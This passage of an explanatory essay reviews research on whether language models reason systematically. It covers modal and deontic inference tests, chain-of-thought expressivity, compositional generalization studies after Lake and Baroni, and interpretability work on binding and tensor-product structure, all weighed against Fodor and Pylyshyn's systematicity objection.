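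The floor is less fair to the best models. Accuracy was 29% on the negative wording "Does it not follow that ...?", compared with 49% to 58% on the other negative wordings. In ordinary English this question often invites agreement that the conclusion does follow. Someone who thinks it doesn't follow might also naturally reply "No, it doesn't", which the answer key marks as wrong. On positive questions alone, Gemma 4 31B accepted 97.7% of the valid inferences and rejected 98% of the invalid ones. The lean in weaker models doesn't depend on negation, since on positive questions, too, only 10 of the 29 models got above 0.5.

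The party example also shows the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn said minds don't have. Hasan and colleagues wrote two versions of the fallacy, one about two people at an event and one about a single person doing two things there. Qwen3 14B rejected the two-person version every time but the one-person version only 4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the two-person version 96% of the time and the one-person version 56% of the time.

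### Obligation and permission

If □ means "it is obligatory that" and ◇ means "it is permitted that", then whatever is obligatory should also be permitted. This inference is valid if every world has at least one accessible world, so that there is always some acceptable way to act. An equivalent form is that whatever isn't permitted isn't obligatory.

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) compared such inferences with matching ones about what is certain or possible. When GPT-4o answered directly, it accepted every reversed inference about obligation but only 57% of the forward ones. For certainty and possibility, it accepted 75% of the reversed inferences and 92% of the forward ones.

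Some of the forward failures come from the test's wording. One item tests whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". GPT-4o's answer was that it doesn't, because "can choose to" suggests that neglecting your health is also fine. Many people would agree. Ozeki and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to expressions like this one.

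People usually reason better about obligations than about abstract rules, but the models did not consistently do so. In single-premise problems, GPT-4o got 84% right for obligation and 94% for certainty, while in two-premise problems it got 78% right for obligation and 63% for certainty. Content also affected GPT-4o's accuracy, which was 94% on single-premise obligations that fit common sense and 72% on those that didn't.

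Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a clearer advantage in Wason's card task. One of their rules is that if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves, and the cards to check are "blood" and "no gloves". Every model did better on rules with "must" or "must not" than on plain rules, by 5 to 45 percentage points. But "must" may not be what helped, because the plain rules paired unrelated things, such as prime numbers and lowercase letters, and so made less sense as rules.

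A different problem appears when logic and ordinary usage conflict. In the standard logic of obligation, "you are obliged to tell the truth" entails "you are obliged to tell the truth or lie", though hardly anyone would accept this inference in conversation. Most people do accept "you may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake", which is invalid in standard logic.

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested models with and without instructions on which standard to use. Models trained to reason at length mostly followed the textbook, which isn't a mistake when the question doesn't specify a standard. But these models only partly changed their answers when the prompt told them to judge by everyday plausibility and common sense. Under that prompt, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models agreed with the textbook about as often as with everyday judgment.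 Reasoning models followed instructions to use formal logic much better.

Real statutes are a harder test of following stated rules. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 6,232 tasks drawn from American rules and regulations. The paper reports that the best model correctly answered 44.4% of one hard set of numerical problems. Such tasks also require reading long documents and doing calculations, so the score doesn't isolate reasoning about obligation.

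### Has anyone tested modal syllogisms?

No published study seems to test language models on Aristotle's modal syllogisms. Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, come close in name. Their "syllogisms" are arguments with "if" or "or" to which they add "certain" or "possible", for example:

- It is certain that Jane is watching a show, or it is certain that John is reading a book.
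- It is not certain that Jane is watching a show.
- So it is certain that John is reading a book.

This is valid because of "or" and "not" alone, so a model could answer correctly without knowing what "certain" means. But on a sample of questions, OpenAI's o1 got only 77% of those with "certain" right, compared with all of those with "possible" or no modal word. The models leaned towards answering "no" when the question was about certainty. In 710 human answers, the modal word made no significant difference.

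The 2025 obligation study includes arguments closer to Aristotle's. In one pattern, all first-year students must submit a paper, Mia is a first-year student, and so Mia must submit a paper. This resembles the Barbara that Aristotle accepted, with one person in place of a class, and GPT-4o got every example of it right. But the study doesn't include the Barbara he rejected, where "necessarily" is in the other premise. A model that copied "must" from the premises into the conclusion would get the student argument right but the diseased elms argument wrong.

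The two Barbaras would make a good matched pair, since only the position of "necessarily" changes. But Aristotle, Theophrastus and Łukasiewicz each judged the pair differently, so a fair test would have to state which reading of "necessarily" applies, just as Andrieu and Sileo state the frame condition. The formal theory is also unfinished. *A Logic for Aristotle's Modal Syllogistic* (2021) leaves open whether its rules can prove everything that is true in all of its models.

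### One pass or many steps

A model that answers directly runs the question through its layers once before answering. If it writes out its reasoning first, it runs the layers again for each new token and can use what it has already written. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that the number of layers limits how many computations a model can do one after another in a single pass, and that writing T intermediate steps raises this limit to T.

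According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a transformer without intermediate steps can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve using "and", "or", "not" and majority gates. A majority gate turns on if most of its inputs are on. If the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a simple machine that reads its input one symbol at a time. A single pass can't simulate all of them unless two complexity classes that most theorists think are different are the same. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey these results and conclude that transformers with written steps are strictly more powerful.

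Modal problems are well suited to step-by-step written reasoning. To reject the inference from p to □◇p, a reasoner has to propose some worlds, check that they satisfy the stated condition, and evaluate the formula from the inside out. Flash did this in its reasoning mode on a problem with no condition on accessibility. It considered a world with no accessible worlds, found the premise trivially true there, and concluded that the inference fails. Across the 400 accessibility pairs of the wider set, reasoning raised Flash's score from 5.8% to 92.5%. A medium amount of reasoning raised Luna's from 18.2% to 63.7%.

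The circuit theorems can't explain why Flash failed without these steps, though. They apply to inputs that grow without limit. Andrieu and Sileo's formulas are short, and their counterexamples in the core have at most three worlds. A large enough network could handle all of them in one pass, and Sonnet got most of them right that way. Flash's 4.4% therefore reflects what it learned to do in a single pass, not a limit of its architecture. Flash had the same weights in both modes, so it had also learned a way to check an inference against a stated rule, but it used this only when it could write the steps down.

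Asking for an explanation is less effective. In an earlier trial on 50 pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 4% when answering directly and 30% when the prompt asked for a derivation of up to five sentences, while Flash's reasoning mode scored 86%. One of GPT-4.1's errors was to accept the inference from "necessarily p" to "necessarily necessarily p" in T. Its explanation was that since every accessible world sees itself, whatever is true at all accessible worlds is also true at all the worlds they see. That step needs transitivity, which T doesn't require.

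Step-by-step reasoning helped less consistently in the tests with ordinary modal words. In Holliday and colleagues' study, it raised accuracy on the undisputed inferences from 65% to 87% for the open model Mixtral 8x22B, but only from 89.5% to 90.5% for Llama 3.1 405B. On Ozeki and colleagues' single-premise problems about obligation, GPT-4o gained one percentage point and Microsoft's Phi-4 lost four. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help GPT-4o with "can choose to" because the model had already interpreted the phrase as offering a choice.

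## Do today's networks answer the systematicity objection?

Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection concerned thought in general, and logic was only one of their examples, so experiments with invented languages and studies of what happens inside language models bear on it as much as tests of syllogisms do. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents a version of the objection in which networks either can't match people's systematic behaviour or match it only by running a symbol system. Behavioural tests can show whether networks are systematic, but researchers have to look inside a systematic network to find out whether it is running a symbol system.

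### Learning to "jump twice"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested recurrent networks on translating 20,910 short commands into actions. "Jump thrice" becomes three jumps, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes two left turns, a jump and three steps. They tried 180 network designs. The table shows the average score of the best design on each test.

| Commands in the test | Best score |
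|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

In the last test, the networks had also trained on every kind of command with "walk", "run" and "look". Anyone who knows what "jump", "run" and "run twice" mean also knows what "jump twice" means, but the networks almost never got it right. They did better with "turn left" because commands such as "walk left" also include a left turn, so their training had covered that action in many contexts.

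Adding some combined "jump" commands to the training set raised the score only gradually, to 38% with eight of them and 88% with 32. A learner with a rule for "twice" would not need so many. Even a network that did well with "turn left" failed on "jump right and turn left", though it translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that no mind has gaps of this kind.

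### Practice on a hundred thousand small languages

The newer transformer design didn't solve the problem by itself, since an ordinary transformer still got over 99% of the "jump" combinations wrong. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, kept the transformer and changed its training. Each training item used a different small language. The input gave some phrases in that language with their translations, followed by a new phrase to translate. After 100,000 such languages, they froze the weights and gave the network a new language. Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning, because the network practises learning from examples rather than practising a single task.

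In one version of the test language, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" repeats the previous circle three times. "Blicket" puts the next circle between two copies of the previous one, and "kiki" swaps what comes before and after it. "Wif blicket dax kiki lug" therefore means blue, green, red, green.

Twenty-five people learned the language from 14 examples and gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time. The best of the trained networks scored 82.4% when it picked its answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, and 100% when it always gave its most probable answer. The first score is close to people's partly because Lake and Baroni mixed typical human mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people made them. The perfect score is better evidence of what the network could do. With similar training, a network got only 0.22% of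 the "jump" combinations wrong, and Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

They reported that the network still failed every command that needed more actions than it had produced in training. They expect meta-learning to work only when a new task resembles the practice tasks.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found these limits to be tight. They tested the published network on 100 random new phrases from the same kind of language, trying each phrase with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 phrases and always wrong on 25.

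One phrase has the form "red surround yellow after yellow thrice", where "surround", "after" and "thrice" stand for the words that work like "blicket", "kiki" and "fep". The correct answer is three yellows, then red, yellow, red. The network gave this answer for 46% of the assignments, or 70% if we also accept an answer that groups the words differently. It had no trouble with "yellow surround yellow after yellow thrice". Its accuracy was 62% when green was the colour that the examples showed only on its own and 16% when yellow was, although the choice of colour should make no difference.

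The rules the network could learn also depended closely on its training. The practice languages had rules that produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a new word for "repeat five times", but not one for "repeat nine times" or "repeat once". When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained another network without any rules that produced four circles, it could not reliably learn "repeat four times", even though its training had included rules that produced three and five.

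Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new phrases, so people might fail on some of them too. But an adult who understands "three times" and "five times" is very unlikely to be baffled by "four times". The networks' systematicity came from their training and extended only to the range of rules in the practice languages.

Practice could still be part of why people are systematic. Lake and Baroni point out that children get better at learning words as they grow, and that mathematics and logic take years of schooling. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a network that could handle new combinations of colours and animals after meta-learning. Like people, it learned better when the examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

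### Keeping track of who loves what

A language model that reads "Ann loves pie, Bob loves jam, Tim loves rice" and has to say what Bob loves needs to bind "jam" to "Bob", much as a reader of a syllogism has to bind "bakers" to the role of middle term. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that a model gives an entity and its attribute the same internal label, whatever the words are, and answers the question by looking up the label.

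*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) considers three ways to retrieve the answer. The model could find the item in the second group, find the item grouped with "Bob", or follow a stored pointer to "jam" itself. Researchers can tell these apart by copying the model's internal signal into a run on a different text, such as "Sue loves jam, Tim loves rice, Bob loves pie". The model should then answer "rice" if the signal encodes a position, "pie" if it encodes Bob, and "jam" if it encodes the answer.

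Earlier work favoured the positional mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* proposes the other two to explain what happens when that mechanism fails, which it does when a text mentions more groups. But the pointer fails if "jam" is missing from the new text. Looking for the item grouped with the queried word can't work for "Who loves jam?", because "Bob" comes before "jam" and the model reads from left to right.

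These experiments can show what information a model uses to bind words, but they don't show a single general mechanism for binding, which a classical system would have.

### Heads that respond to sameness

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Meta's Llama 3 70B completes patterns of random words. The third word repeats the first in an ABA pattern, such as "cat moon cat", and the second in an ABB pattern, such as "cat moon moon". Gary Marcus and colleagues used similar patterns in 1999 to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants. After seeing two examples of a pattern, Llama completed a third correctly 95% of the time.

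Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that do this. Heads in early layers compare the words and mark each as A or B. Heads in middle layers use the earlier examples to predict whether A or B comes next. Heads in late layers then find the word that has that role in the current example.

To test this account, they compared texts containing "cat moon cat" with texts containing "moon cat cat". The third word is "cat" in both, but it is the A word in the first text and the B word in the second. When they copied the early heads' output at that word from the second run into the first, the model's prediction shifted towards the answer for the second pattern. Since the word was the same, the heads must have passed on its role in the pattern. Switching off the most important heads quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while switching off other heads in the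 same layers did so only when almost no heads were left.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes a general standard for such experiments. Suppose we think a vector encodes which pattern applies. If we change the vector and run the network, the result should match what we get by changing the pattern in an explicit description of the task. The standard is weaker if the researcher has too much freedom in matching the network's states to the description.

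By this standard, Llama seems to have an internal variable for a word's role in these patterns. The experiment doesn't show that Llama uses such variables in every kind of reasoning. The early and middle heads also kept some information about the particular words, which Yang and colleagues suggest might explain content effects.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied where such variables come from. They trained transformers the size of GPT-2 Small on ABA and ABB patterns. For each network, they averaged the internal states at the third word over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts, then added the difference between the two averages to the network's state on a new prompt. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which this changed the network's answer to the one that fits the other pattern.

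| What varied in training | Least varied | Flip rate | More varied | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words or more | near 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of words that kept to one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

Ordinary tests can miss these differences. Networks trained with each word in only one role still scored near 100% on tests with the same restriction, because knowing which words were A words was enough. When Li and Webb swapped the words' roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but those with larger vocabularies passed, presumably because the pattern was easier to learn than the role of every word.

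The architecture mattered much less. A plain network without attention had a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, although it needed about twice as much training as the transformer to reach its best accuracy. The results were similar for a binding task, in which the network had to answer "tall" after "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob".

The flip rate shows that a network represents the pattern in the same way whatever the words are. But the pattern is a variable with only two values, ABA and ABB. Classical symbols can combine into larger symbols, which this experiment doesn't test. The small transformers also developed only the first of Llama's three groups of heads.

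### Editing one part of a vector

Smolensky's tensor products offer a way to test for structure with parts. In the earlier example, the code for "all bakers are artists" was (4, −2, 3, 1). To replace "artists" with "chemists", we subtract the code for "artists" as predicate, (3, −3, 1, −1), and add the code for "chemists" as predicate, (0, 0, 2, −2). The result, (1, 1, 4, 0), is the code for "all bakers are chemists". Replacing just one part of the sentence changes all four numbers.

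McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tried such edits on real language models. Smolensky is one of the authors. Nobody had designed these models to use tensor products, so the team first trained a small program to find vectors for words and roles whose products, added together and rescaled, came close to a model's own vectors. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they replaced the model's vectors for its entire input with these approximations, leaving only the instructions and other fixed text alone. Across six tasks, including arithmetic, Python code and syllogisms, the model's accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. (It got 76% of the syllogisms right to begin with.)

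They then edited single parts. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. The model then behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Thirty-one types of edit worked 90% of the time on average. For edits that changed a word's role, changing that word's vector alone was not enough, so the model must spread information about structure over many words.

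In GPT-OSS, adding and subtracting parts that no single unit represents changed the model's behaviour as predicted. This is strong evidence against Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that the parts of a tensor product can't affect behaviour.

A model could still store each combination, such as "scientist as subject", as a separate item. McCoy and colleagues tested for this by hiding some combinations from their approximating program. If the model stored combinations separately, the program could do no better than chance on the hidden ones. With three hidden words to place in three positions, chance is one in six. The program approximating GPT-OSS did much better than chance on every task except arithmetic.

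This shows that the model's codes are systematic, but not that the model could use a word in a role the word never had in training. McCoy and colleagues note that networks often fail at this. For example, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may build systematic codes only for the combinations of words and roles it includes.

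### Proofs that a program checks

Language models also write long mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language with a program that checks every step. Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) that dozens of AI agents, directed by one researcher, had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem, which mathematicians proved in the 1990s, states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2.

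The checker is a classical system, and it guarantees that the finished proof is correct, however many wrong steps the model tried. A classical theorist can therefore say that the reliability comes from the symbols, as it did in the hybrid syllogism system with a symbolic prover.

But someone or something other than the checker has to choose the steps, and a long proof applies the same rules to thousands of new expressions. A network that could only repeat familiar combinations could not do this, so the proof counts against the claim that networks can't behave systematically, though it doesn't explain why they do. It would also help to know how often the checker accepts a model's first attempt at a step, and whether that depends on the step's form or its subject matter.

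### Who thinks the objection has been met?

Yang and colleagues think that networks have learned to process symbols. In their view, critics were wrong to say that networks need built-in symbols for abstract reasoning, but Fodor and Pylyshyn may have been right that such reasoning needs symbols of some kind.

McCoy and colleagues hold that neural networks approach symbol systems without exactly becoming them, a view that Smolensky proposed in 1988 and that they call limitivism. In one experiment, they trained a decoder to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that a language model computes for the sentence's final full stop. The decoder got 71% of complex sentences exactly right from vectors in a middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% from tensor product approximations of those vectors, although it had never trained on the approximations. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model has a symbolic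 structure but realises it imperfectly.

Psychologists had taken people's ability to combine ideas in new ways as evidence that the mind works with symbols. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that this evidence is now weaker, because networks show comparable abilities when judged by the same standards. They still use symbols to describe the problems that minds solve, such as following a grammar, but think that networks give a better account of how minds solve them. They also note that today's networks learn from language and code, which symbolic systems helped to produce.

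Goodale and Mascarenhas say that the challenge "remains unmet". They say ordinary networks neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity without strong built-in constraints that make them imitate symbol systems. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) also denies that networks have human-like systematic compositionality. In 2023 the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum defended the language of thought, the theory that people think in a symbolic code. One feature they looked for was independence between a role and its filler, which is close to what McCoy and colleagues tested in GPT-OSS.

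Others think the question itself was a mistake. *The Systematicity Challenge, Symbols, and Emergence in Connectionist Networks*, a blog post, describes eliminative connectionism, the view that a system that behaves intelligently is intelligent and needs no explanation in terms of symbols. The post suggests that much of the AI industry implicitly agrees. Griffiths and colleagues reject the question more mildly, arguing that we don't have to choose between symbols and networks if symbols describe the problem and networks describe the process.

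### Where they disagree

Some of these disagreements are about what needs explaining. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with four sentences, "Ann sees Ann", "Ann sees Bob", "Bob sees Ann" and "Bob sees Bob". A speaker who had memorised the list would behave perfectly systematically, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker knows all four sentences and nobody knows only three. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) stresses that Fodor and Pylyshyn meant compositionality as a property of mental representations, so high test scores can't answer them. McCoy and colleagues' experiments are relevant because they show that a network's representations aren't just a list.

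A second disagreement is about whether training can explain systematicity. Li and Webb found that the same architecture can become systematic or not, depending on its training data. Fodor and Pylyshyn could say this was their point, since the architecture allows both outcomes. A connectionist can reply that varied experience makes shortcuts fail, and that everyone's experience is varied enough. This would explain why we don't meet people with strange gaps.

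The difficulty is that today's networks learn from much more experience than people do. Li and Webb's networks trained on up to five million prompts, while infants in studies like Marcus's hear only a few minutes of speech, although they bring months of earlier experience. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that people learn language from 10 million to 100 million words, and language models from trillions. Classical theorists have a difficulty too, because they must explain where a mind's general rules come from.

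The two sides disagree about how many mistakes a systematic thinker can make. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked only that people make similar inferences "pretty generally", and the people in Lake and Baroni's experiment got one answer in five wrong. The kind of mistake may matter more than the number. Someone who knows a rule but is careless should make about as many mistakes with yellow circles as with green ones, whereas Lake and Baroni's network did much worse with yellow. But people would also do badly on this test, because they misjudge arguments about roses and flowers more often than arguments of the same form about cats.
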